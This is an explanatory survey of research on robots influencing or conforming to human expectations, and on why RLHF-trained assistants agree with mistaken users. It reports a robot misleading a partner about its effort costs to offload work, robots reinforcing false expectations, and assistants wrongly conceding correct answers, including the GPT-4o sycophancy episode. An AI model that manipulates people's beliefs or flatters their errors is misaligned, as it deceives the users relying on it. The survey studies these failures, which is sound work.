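The robot's θ is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25. If both values are known, the robot carries two plates in each round. It earns 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the person earns 4 while doing nothing.

Suppose the person doesn't know the robot's θ, and the robot carries only one plate in the first round. A second plate would have added 1 point and 3θ of effort, so a robot that wasn't trying to influence anyone would have carried it if θ were below 1/3. The trusting person concludes that θ is above 1/3 and carries two plates in the second round. The robot's return rises to 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, while the person's falls to 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2, and the table is one plate short.

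A person who understands that the robot might be trying to influence them is only sometimes protected. If they already have good reason to think θ is low, seeing the robot carry a single plate won't change their mind, and the robot does best to carry all four. If they start out thinking any value from 0 to 1.5 is equally likely, the trick works on them too.

This kind of influence can benefit both sides. When Losey and Sadigh simulated a person and a robot pushing a table, the robot first pulled it the wrong way, which convinced the simulated person to take over. Both did better than with the other strategies tested. But if the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions in the way the robot assumed, the pulling was wasted effort and could make this strategy the worse choice.

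The researchers also asked 10 volunteers to help a virtual robot balance a pole on a moving cart. One version of the robot always helped. The other, which also had an incentive to get people involved, pushed the wrong way at the start. People did more of the work with this version, but the pole stayed upright for less time. Their agreement that the robot's goal was to keep the pole upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale, even though this was still one of its goals. They reported understanding the two robots about equally well (5.45 and 5.05, p = 0.38), even though they had misread one of them.

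### Moving for one person's view

The original legibility formula assumes that the observer knows the robot's exact position at every moment. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, instead calculate the cost of the path as it appears on a flat image from the observer's position:

C_view(path) = C(T(path))

where T projects the path onto that image. From the side, a swing to the right is hard to see because it mostly changes the arm's distance from the viewer. The bottle that is further away looks higher in the image, so the adjusted robot exaggerates upwards instead.

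In an online test with a simulated robot arm seen from two angles, people guessed the goal correctly 20% of the time when the robot ignored their viewpoint and 44% when it took their viewpoint into account. Even the higher rate was below the 50% expected from guessing randomly between two bottles. For some viewpoints, changing how the arm moves may not be enough to make its goal clear.

The same method can account for objects that block the view. Exaggerating a motion doesn't raise the legibility score while the robot is hidden, so the robot exaggerates where the observer can see it. In a test with 94 responses, a dot passed behind a screen with a small window. A path that went past the window conveyed the goal significantly better than one planned as if there were no screen (p = 0.010).

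If several people are watching, a path that suits one may confuse another. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, planned routes for a robot waiter that could approach either of two tables. Their formula gives each point on the route a weight based on how near it is to the centre of a particular diner's view:

visibility = max(0, 1 − angle / 60°)

The angle is measured from the diner's line of sight, so the robot gets no credit for signals outside a 120° field of view. In an online study, 300 participants watched videos showing the view from five seats at one table and used a slider to indicate which table they thought the robot was approaching as it moved.

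The diner with the worst view could see the robot only 25% of the time on the standard route to their table, and 43% of the time on the route planned for them. When the robot used their personal route, diners with poor views read its intention correctly for a longer stretch at the end of the journey. Those with good views gained little or did worse. Routes planned for one diner were often less clear to the others, so a restaurant would have to decide whose understanding mattered most.

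Even some diners who benefited were confused more often. On routes to their own table, one diner's average rose from 0.38 moments of confusion per video to 0.81. Taylor and colleagues suspect that a sharp turn made the robot look as if it would pass by. Their model inferred the goal from how efficient it would be to reach each table from the robot's current position, but participants more often mentioned the direction the robot was moving. Many also looked at the robot's eyes, which the model left out. When asked how they would make their own path clear as a server, 156 participants mentioned eye contact or gaze and 88 mentioned a direct path.

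### Observers who are also moving

Someone walking towards a robot in a corridor needs to know which side it will pass on, but has little need to know its final destination. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) compared five ways for a robot to handle this encounter. Forty-five people walked back and forth in a corridor 2 metres wide, putting stickers on a board at each end, while the robot came the other way. After each trial, they rated the robot on nine-point scales.

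| What the robot signalled | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing the side that was emerging | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Passing side, adapted to the person's predicted choice | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Passing side, chosen at random beforehand | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| Nothing beyond avoiding collisions | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 |

The two methods that adapted to the person scored significantly higher for competence than the other three. The robot that signalled its destination scored lowest because the most legible route to the end of a corridor is straight down it, which is also where the person is walking. One participant complained that the robot "took the same path I was moving". People also changed speed more abruptly with this robot than with any robot that signalled a passing side.

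Clarity ratings alone would not have revealed these differences, because participants' answers about whether they could quickly and accurately tell the robot's goal did not differ significantly across the five methods. In a second study, with 45 participants, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, but their ratings didn't consistently reflect the benefit. The participants in the first study weren't really novices, since they rated their familiarity with robotics at 3.68 out of 5 on average.

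Legible motion can also show people when a robot has misunderstood them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, designed a robot arm that guesses which object a joystick user wants and helps them reach it. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, ordinary help doesn't show which one the robot has in mind. Their robot prefers actions with a high value of

log P(action | inferred goal) − log P(action | most likely alternative)

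balanced against progress towards the goal. The user can let go of the joystick if the robot has guessed correctly or correct it early if it hasn't. The arm takes more control as it becomes more confident and gets closer to the object. In studies with 20 people in simulation and 15 using a real arm, this improved users' understanding of what the robot believed and reduced their effort.

### Would people's ratings favour legible motion?

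These experiments can't show directly what a robot would learn from novices' approval, but one of them compares people's ratings with how well they worked with the robot. Dragan had 18 people prepare orders with a robot. The robot reached for a cup, and the person had to work out which one and gather the matching ingredients. Each person worked with three versions: one moved legibly, one moved predictably, and one avoided collisions without regard to how its movement looked.

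When the choice of cup was ambiguous, people identified it 33% faster with the legible robot than with the predictable one. They didn't finish the whole task significantly faster, partly because some looked back to check their guess. Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible robot when asked to choose. Yet on separate scales for qualities such as trust, safety and fluency, it scored at most slightly higher than the predictable robot, and none of those differences was significant. People may therefore show a clearer preference for legibility when they compare robots directly than when they rate them on scales, although the study was small.

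People also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, and some called it direct or efficient, although it was neither. After finding the motion helpful, they seem to have decided that they would have expected it. When people only watched the robot and didn't need to coordinate with it, about 70% correctly said that the predictable motion was more predictable. Raters who watch video clips, as they often do in RLHF, may therefore reward different motion from people who work beside the robot.

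Ratings could correct one weakness of the observer models, because a person can give a low rating to a robot that seems to be heading for neither object. But a reward model would learn to penalise such movements only if raters saw them, and raters don't always recognise pointless motion. A couple of Dragan's participants rated the robot that ignored its observer as the most intelligent of the three, and one thought its erratic arm was searching before it chose a cup.

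## What does a robot give up when it acts as people expect?

A self-driving car can change lanes with sharp, precisely calculated moves because it senses and steers better than a person. A passenger who assumes the car drives about as well as they do may find those moves reckless. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to introduce robots that adjust their plans to match people's expectations. Legible motion wouldn't help the passenger, who already knows where the car is going but has a different idea of how it should get there.

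A plan is explicable if it is close to what the observer would expect, given their mental model of the robot. Explicability resembles predictability, but Kulkarni and colleagues point out that predictable motion relies on common sense, such as the idea that a hand will move in a straight line. People share no such idea of how a robot should serve drinks or merge into traffic, so the robot needs a fuller model of what the observer believes.

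### Planning with two models

An explicable planner uses a model of what the robot can do and an estimate of what the observer thinks it can do. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, look for a plan that the robot can really carry out and that seems nearly as cheap as possible in the observer's model. A common way to do this is to minimise

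cost(plan) + λ × distance(plan, expected plan)

The cost comes from the robot's own model, the distance measures how far the plan departs from the observer's expectations, and the weight λ sets how much that departure matters.

Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel by three routes. The receptionist expects it to use the front corridor, which normally takes 6 minutes. But a cleaner has just waxed the floor there, so the robot would have to move slowly, taking 18 minutes. The receptionist doesn't know about the wax. The lobby route also crosses some of it, while the back corridor is clear. The distance below is the number of extra minutes the receptionist thinks a route would take.

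| Route | Real time | Believed time | Distance | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 2 | Total, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front corridor | 18 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Lobby | 12 | 8 | 2 | 13 | 16 | 20 |
| Back corridor | 10 | 10 | 4 | 12 | 18 | 26 |

The robot takes the back corridor if λ is below 1, the lobby if it is between 1 and 3, and the front corridor if it is above 3. In the last case, it spends 8 extra minutes on each delivery to avoid surprising the receptionist.

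Kulkarni and colleagues treat the human's model as "a guide, and not an oracle", because the plan has to work in the robot's own model. If boxes completely blocked the front corridor, no value of λ would send the robot that way. With λ at 4, it would go through the lobby, and the receptionist would still be a little surprised.

### Where the expectations come from

For a simulated car, Kulkarni and colleagues built the human's model from a questionnaire. Twenty licensed drivers answered eight questions about how a self-driving car should behave, such as whether it should signal before changing lanes. The model used the majority's answers and left out two questions that divided the drivers. For a delivery robot, an expert wrote the model based on what people usually expect of similar machines.

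The model produces expected plans, but it doesn't show which departures from them people mind. To find out, the researchers showed the drivers simulations of 40 plans and asked them to label each action as explicable or inexplicable. A plan's score is the share of its actions that people found explicable, so a four-action plan with one odd action scores 0.75. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict these scores from three measures of the distance between the robot's plan and the expected one. The simplest is

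action distance = 1 − (number of actions in both plans) / (number of actions in either plan)

Action distance ignores the order of actions. A plan to signal after changing lanes has an action distance of 0 from a plan to signal first, although signalling afterwards makes no sense to other drivers. Of the other two measures, one compares the states the plans pass through, and the other compares how earlier actions make later ones possible.

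The planner then searched for plans with high predicted scores. This is close to RLHF, with the statistical model serving as the reward model. If drivers call a manoeuvre inexplicable because they underestimate the car, the planner will tend to avoid it. Unlike in RLHF, the plan must still reach its goal in the robot's own model, within a limit on cost. The researchers also asked people whether an action fitted their expectations, whereas an RLHF rater who gives a surprising action a low score doesn't say whether they did so because it was surprising or because it was bad.

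In all 13 new driving problems, ten people scored the method's plans as more explicable than the most efficient plans. The explicable plan was less efficient in seven of these problems and equally efficient in six. In all eight delivery problems, which nine people labelled, the explicable plan was less efficient. The robot could have carried drinks and electronic devices on one tray, but people expected it to make separate trips.

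Those trips may have been worthwhile, because a cup can tip over and soak a device. The expert gave shared trays a higher cost in the human's model to reflect this risk, so following people's expectations may have corrected an omission in the robot's own costs. The extra cost of an explicable plan is a real loss only if the robot's model is more accurate than the human's.

### Learning expectations by comparison

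Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, extend the idea to robots that learn by trial and error and can't be sure what their actions will do. Their robot maximises

expected return − λ × D_KL(robot's trajectories ‖ expected trajectories)

D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero if each trajectory is exactly as likely as the person expects.

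To calculate the divergence directly, the robot would need to know both the person's believed dynamics and the policy they expect. Gong and Zhang show that a single score for each step contains all the necessary information:

u = log(believed probability of the outcome) + log(probability of the action the person expects)

Suppose a passenger thinks there is an 80% chance that a car will brake and a 90% chance that braking will slow it down. If the car brakes and slows down, that outcome scores log(0.8 × 0.9), or about −0.3. If the passenger gives a swerve only a 5% chance but is equally confident that it would work, a successful swerve scores about −3.1. The robot learns these scores from people who watch pairs of clips and pick the one that is more expected. Unlike Gong and Zhang's earlier method for ratings, this method doesn't have to separate people's wishes from their beliefs, because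 it only needs to predict what will surprise them.

This objective gives the robot a reason to avoid situations in which the person is wrong about the dynamics. A robot that grips ice well would tend to stay off the ice in front of someone who expects the robot to slip, so that person would have fewer chances to learn that it grips well. The robot also has an incentive to go where outcomes are more random. Its choices matter less there, so its path is more likely to match the expected one even if its policy doesn't.

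Gong and Zhang tested the method on four simulated navigation tasks in which reaching the goal earned 100 points. The table compares the method's average return with the average returns of ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses only the task reward, and Christiano and colleagues' method, trained only on judgements of which clip showed more expected behaviour.

| Simulated observer's false belief | Task reward only | Task reward and expectedness | Expectedness only |
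|---|---|---|---|
| Going near a pit is risky (first map) | 97.5 | 95.5 | 74.5 |
| Going near a pit is risky (second map) | 95.7 | 94.1 | 23.3 |
| Ice is slippery and sand is easy, but the robot gets stuck on sand | 94.5 | 96.8 | −50.8 |
| Ice is slippery and sand is easy, but sand is only slow | 93.3 | 92.4 | 26.5 |

The combined method lost at most 2 points. It took the expected route over sand when sand was only slow, and crossed the ice when sand would have trapped the robot. But the researchers chose λ by hand, so the small losses partly reflect their choice. Gong and Zhang attribute the poor results in the last column to the difficulty of learning from comparisons when rewards come late or rarely, so those results aren't clear evidence of the harm false beliefs do.

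They also ran a study with real people, who judged a simulated car on a sleety road. Braking works poorly in sleet, so when the car in front slows suddenly, the best response is to steer into another lane. Yet 12 of 14 participants expected braking to slow the car effectively. The researchers trained three cars, told 11 new participants about the sleet, and asked them to rate the cars from 1 to 10.

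The car trained only on expectedness stayed in its lane and braked, which brought it dangerously close to the car in front. Its average rating was 5.9. The car trained on the task reward steered away at once and received 5.0. The car trained with the combined method braked first, then steered, and received 7.6. The ratings differed significantly across the three cars (p = 0.037), but that test doesn't establish that people preferred dangerous braking to prompt steering. Surprisingly, the safest response got the lowest average, even though the people who supplied the training data had rated distance from the car in front as the most important factor they were asked about.

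### When the expected action is dangerous

*Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) describes a robot arm that hands a box to a person. It can put the box down nearby, at a small risk of tipping over a cup, or further away. The person expects it to use the nearby spot. If the cup is empty, the robot should do so, but if the cup is full, a spill could cause an electric shock. The person may not be able to see whether the cup is full, so they expect the same thing in both cases.

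Suppose the near spot is worth 12 points and the far spot 10. Spilling a full cup loses 200 points, and the chance of tipping it at the near spot is 5%. The expected loss is 10 points, so the near spot is worth 2 when the cup is full. The person still thinks the near spot is 2 points better than the far spot. A robot that subtracts λ times this difference from the far spot's value will therefore choose the near spot whenever λ is above 4. The weighted sum does not directly limit how much the robot can lose by conforming.

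Hanni and colleagues add such a limit. Their planner chooses the policy with the highest return in the human's model, but only from policies that satisfy

real return ≥ δ × best possible real return

in every state, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.8 and a full cup, a policy must earn at least 8 points, so the planner rules out the near spot. With an empty cup the limit is 9.6, and the near spot passes.

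This approach measures safety by average return, so it can still allow rare accidents. If the chance of tipping a full cup were 1%, the near spot would be worth 10 points, the same as the far one. The robot could then act as people expect and cause a spill about once in every hundred handovers. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) instead sets separate limits on safety risk and lost task performance, and applies them to robots that are still learning. The paper tests this method in simulation and on a robot arm that set a table.

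Both kinds of limit protect people from their own false beliefs only if the robot's model is right. Its designers could forget that cups can spill, as the delivery robot's costs suggest, and the near spot would then pass every test.

### Conforming or explaining

A robot that knows about a misconception can also try to correct it. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe how a robot can use the same mental model to conform to people's expectations or to change them through explanation.

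The main argument for conforming is that people can coordinate with a robot more easily, and may trust it more, if it doesn't surprise them. Conforming also spares them explanations, which take effort to follow and may be impractical during an emergency or over a poor radio link. But the robot may waste time or energy by conforming, and any waste recurs next time because the misconception stays in place. Kulkarni and colleagues note that conforming to or reinforcing a wrong expectation could, in the extreme case, be deceptive.

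Chakraborti and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their planner picks a plan and an explanation together, so that the plan looks like the best one once the person has heard the explanation. Among these pairs, it minimises

(number of facts explained) + α × (extra cost of the plan)

In the parcel example, the front corridor needs no explanation but takes 8 minutes longer than the fastest route. The lobby takes 2 minutes longer, and the robot has to explain that the front corridor is slow. The back corridor is the fastest, but the robot has to explain that both other routes are slow. If each explained fact counts as 1 and each lost minute as α, the totals are 8α for the front corridor, 1 + 2α for the lobby and 2 for the back corridor. The robot conforms and takes the front corridor if α is below 1/6, compromises on the lobby if α is between 1/6 and 1/2, and gives the full explanation and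 takes the back corridor if α is above 1/2.

Sometimes a robot can't avoid explaining its actions. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot searching a damaged building on behalf of a commander whose map is outdated. The route the commander expects no longer exists. The robot can either clear rubble from another passage and explain one change to the map, or go through a gap in a collapsed wall and explain three.

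In a test of the trade-off, 27 people looked at maps and at routes planned for a mock rescue, and judged whether each route was the best one. They could ask for an explanation, but lost a few points if they did.

| Type of plan | Average cost to the robot | Average number of facts explained |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Fully explicable | 16 | 0 |

The fully explicable plans cost nearly three times as much as the robot's best ones, though the ratio depends on the maps the researchers chose. People asked for explanations significantly less often when the plan was explicable, but they still did so about a third of the time. The compromise shortened the explanations, but people requested them about as often as they did for the robot's best plan, because both plans looked wrong on their map.

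The balance also depends on how long people will be around the robot. Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, assume that a robot's odd behaviour becomes less surprising with repetition. If each surprise counts γ times as much as the one before, the total after T repetitions is

surprise × (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

Suppose a robot loses 3 points the first time it surprises people and 1 point each time it conforms. If γ is 0.9, the penalty for each later surprise is 10% smaller than the last. Over 10 repetitions, the robot loses about 20 points by surprising people and 10 by conforming. Over 50 repetitions, it loses about 30 by surprising people and 50 by conforming, so it would do better to let people get used to its behavior. The researchers assumed the value of γ and didn't measure how quickly real people adapt.

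They also consider changing the robot's surroundings. In their example, customers expect a restaurant robot to pass between two tables, but it has to go round them. Two barriers would make the longer route look sensible, so customers' expectations would be more accurate and the robot's route would be no longer than before. In a simulation, the barriers weren't worth installing for a single visit, but they were for customers whom the robot might serve up to ten times.

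### Delivering the outcome instead of the expected route

A person usually cares more about what a robot achieves than whether it follows the expected steps. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) therefore propose that the robot work out which outcomes the person expected, then achieve them in the real task or recognise that it can't.

Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a robot with two switches, one of which leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor has mixed up the switches, so they write a reward function that favours the one they think is safe, and the robot ends up in the unsafe state. A reward function that made the robot press the correct switch would look wrong to the supervisor. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that there may be no reward function that gives the desired result in both the person's model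 and the real world. The example depends on the reward being for pressing a particular switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would work in both, but people often reward the steps they have in mind as well as the result.

To recover the expected outcomes, the method first finds the best policies for the person's reward function in the person's model. The person might want any state that all these policies visit, and might want to avoid any state that none of them visits. The robot then looks for a policy that satisfies all these possible wishes in the real environment. If it can't find one, it asks the person about the states that prevent this.

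If boxes block the front corridor in the parcel example, the robot can't fully follow the receptionist's best plan, which visits the front corridor and the delivery room and avoids the lobby and the back corridor. The robot might then ask whether it must visit the front corridor and whether it must avoid the back one. If the answer to both is no, it delivers the parcel by the back corridor. If the receptionist says it must avoid both the lobby and the back corridor, it reports that the task is impossible. When the front corridor is only slow, however, the robot can meet every requirement the receptionist might have by taking that corridor, so it never asks and still takes 18 minutes.

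Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five types of grid world with up to 144 squares. It needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and never violated an expectation. A simplified version of an existing method, inverse reward design, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, but it could not ask questions.

The tests had no human participants. The robot already knew the person's model, and a program answered its questions correctly. A real person could answer with the same misconception that made the questions necessary. For example, someone who thinks firm ground is icy may well say that the robot must avoid the cliff edge so that it doesn't fall, and the robot would then take the long way round.

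## Why do assistants trained on human approval agree with mistaken users?

An assistant can meet a user's expectations by agreeing with them. A user who is sure that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania may give a thumbs-up to an assistant that agrees and a thumbs-down to one that correctly answers Harrisburg. Training on that feedback rewards the assistant for agreeing with the user's mistake.

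Training on human approval is the usual explanation for sycophancy, and it is partly right. Raters tend to favour answers that match a user's views, and training can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. But language models also give weight to a user's claims before anyone trains them on ratings. And a user who disagrees with a chatbot is sometimes right.

### Early evidence

Developers first pretrain a chatbot to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. They then usually train it to imitate examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and after that they train it on preferences, for instance with RLHF. Base models haven't been trained on human approval, so any sycophancy they show must have another cause.

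Perez and colleagues reported an early test in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In each prompt, the user stated a view, for example on politics or philosophy, and then asked a multiple-choice question. Models trained with RLHF tended to pick the answer that fitted the user's view. But as Yao, Parihar and colleagues point out in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), large pretrained models already did this, and RLHF neither added to the tendency nor removed it. The questions also concerned opinions, so agreeing with the user wasn't necessarily a mistake.

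In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks. The assistants praised an argument more if the user said they liked it. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. The researchers also credited 15 famous poems to the wrong poets and asked the assistants to analyze them. The assistants could name the real poets when asked, but they often repeated the user's mistake in their analyses.

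In another test, the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Assistants often apologised for correct answers and sometimes replaced them with wrong ones. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

Developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset of human comparisons and had GPT-4 label how each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these labels which reply people had preferred. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

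Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies. The preference for agreement was therefore mild, and measuring it relied on GPT-4's ability to recognise agreement.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested cases where agreeing with the user conflicts with telling the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They compared three replies: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing reply that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but for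 the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure partly reflects a preference for detail, because the bare corrections explained nothing. The agreeing replies were also unusually strong, because the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and used another reward model to pick the best. The 45% figure is better evidence because both replies gave arguments, but it covers only the hardest misconceptions.

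Five crowd workers without internet access also judged each pair of replies, one correcting the misconception with an explanation and the other agreeing with it. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers didn't necessarily hold the misconceptions, so they may have favored the agreeing reply less than the users in the prompts would have.

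Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes during reinforcement learning against the reward model. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often.

### How training amplifies a slight preference

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on such preferences increases agreement. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user.

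Raters' bias enters through comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model explains each such preference by a difference in reward, so the average gap is

reward gap = average of log(P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred))

where the average covers pairs of answers that the base model might give. This holds exactly if the reward model can fit every preference. If it can't, the gap is still positive as long as the raters' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

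Next, developers train the policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from the base model. The ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

where β measures how hard training pushes for reward. The change in the share of agreeing answers is then

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the base model's share of agreeing answers, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β × reward) among agreeing and correcting answers respectively, and Z is its average over all answers. Agreement rises if m₁ > m₀ and falls if m₁ < m₀.

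Suppose the base model agrees that Philadelphia is the capital 30% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. The reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If training reweights answers by exp(reward/0.1), β is 10 and each agreeing answer gains a factor of exp(4.05), about 57.7, over each correcting one. The new share of agreeing answers is

0.3 × 57.7 / (0.3 × 57.7 + 0.7) ≈ 0.96

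So the trained model agrees about 96% of the time, even though raters preferred the correction in four comparisons out of ten.

| Strength of training (β) | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

A smaller bias can also have a large effect. If raters preferred agreement 56% of the time, roughly the largest shift Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature, the share of responses that agree would rise from 30% to 83% with β at 10. With the same β, that share would fall from 30% to below 1% if raters preferred the correction 60% of the time.

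The effect also depends on the base model, because p(1 − p) is small when the model nearly always gives the same answer. If the base model agreed in only one of every thousand answers, training with β at 10 and a 60% preference for agreement would raise agreement to about 5%.

Predictions based on average rewards can also be wrong when training is strong. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while 99% of agreeing answers score −0.2 and the other 1% are so convincing that they score 1. Agreeing answers score lower on average, and training with β at 1 reduces their share from 30% to 26%. But training with β at 10 raises their share to 99%, because it favours the few convincing ones so heavily.

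Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a false belief. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt containing such a belief. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers from another model increased agreement, and the effect grew with the number of answers. The same procedure reduced agreement on the other prompts.

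This may help explain Claude 2's mixed results, since the effect of training depends on the prompts used. It also means that the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. Even so, a model agreed with users more often overall after RLHF than before it.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers when the user's belief is false:

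penalty = max(0, log(m₁/m₀) / β)

In the example, the penalty is log(57.7)/10, or 0.405, which cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 30%. The researchers prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the base model, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the ordinary RLHF policy. It should therefore keep as much as possible of the other behavior learned through RLHF. But the penalty doesn't reduce the base model's existing sycophancy.

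Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. They haven't tested the correction in training, but they cite earlier work that reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score from the reward.

The correction also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. People often imply a belief instead of stating it, and the assistant may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Developers would also have to know which users are mistaken, because penalising every answer that agrees with the user would teach the assistant to contradict users who are right.

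### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The chatbot began praising almost any idea, including harmful ones, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a more detailed second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

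The update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes, which had each looked helpful alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

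A made-up example shows how adding a reward can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores agreeing answers 0.3 points lower than correcting ones, while thumbs ratings score them 0.5 points higher. If the main reward counts for 90% of the total, agreeing answers score 0.22 points lower overall. With β at 10, a model that started at 30% agreement would end up below 5%. If the two rewards count equally, agreeing answers score 0.1 points higher, and the same model would end up at 54% agreement.

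Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they weren't specifically testing for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required before a release measured it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

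The A/B tests tracked thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much people used the model. If users liked being agreed with, these measures would have made a sycophantic model look better. Both the tests and the new training signal relied on users' approval, so they shared this weakness.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B tests looked good.

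The episode shows that user approval can fail to reveal sycophancy in a widely used product. It is weaker evidence that thumbs ratings caused the problem. OpenAI had changed several things at once, published no measurements of each change's effect, and called its explanation an early assessment. It also said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

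### Users and paid annotators

The users who rated GPT-4o's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down had asked the questions themselves, whereas paid annotators usually judge answers to someone else's questions. An annotator who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can mark down an answer that agrees with a user who got it wrong, but that user may not be able to.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when users rate their own conversations than when annotators rate them. Suppose people who hold a misconception prefer an answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers that answer 40% of the time. If the raters are all users who hold the misconception, the agreeing answer's reward is higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the raters are annotators and 30% of them hold it, the agreeing answer wins 52% of comparisons and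 its reward is higher by only about 0.08. Nobody seems to have tested this conjecture directly by training otherwise identical models on the two kinds of feedback.

Separate annotators don't remove the problem if most of them share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suggest that even an annotator who doesn't share it may prefer an answer that agrees with the user, because it seems supportive or saves the user embarrassment. Teaching such annotators the facts wouldn't change their preference.

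Annotators may share other biases. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction. They propose ways to test this but don't yet have data.

### Causes other than approval

Yao and colleagues looked for when in training sycophancy appears. They tested 13 versions of openly available models, from the base model to the released assistant. Most had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B".

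A user's claim changes a model's answer only if it outweighs the model's initial preference. Suppose one model gives Harrisburg 3 times the probability of Philadelphia, and another gives it 50 times. If a user's claim multiplies the odds of Philadelphia by 10 in both models, the first switches to Philadelphia, but the second still favours Harrisburg by 5 to 1. The claim influenced both models equally, but a test that counts changed answers would classify only the first as sycophantic. The second would also be harder to correct if its initial answer were wrong.

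Yao and colleagues therefore measured this influence separately from the initial preference. Every base model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. The researchers compared how strongly each base model and its released version responded to ten pairs of sentences, and the two responded in the same direction in 196 of 200 cases. So some deference to users comes from pretraining, which involves no raters.

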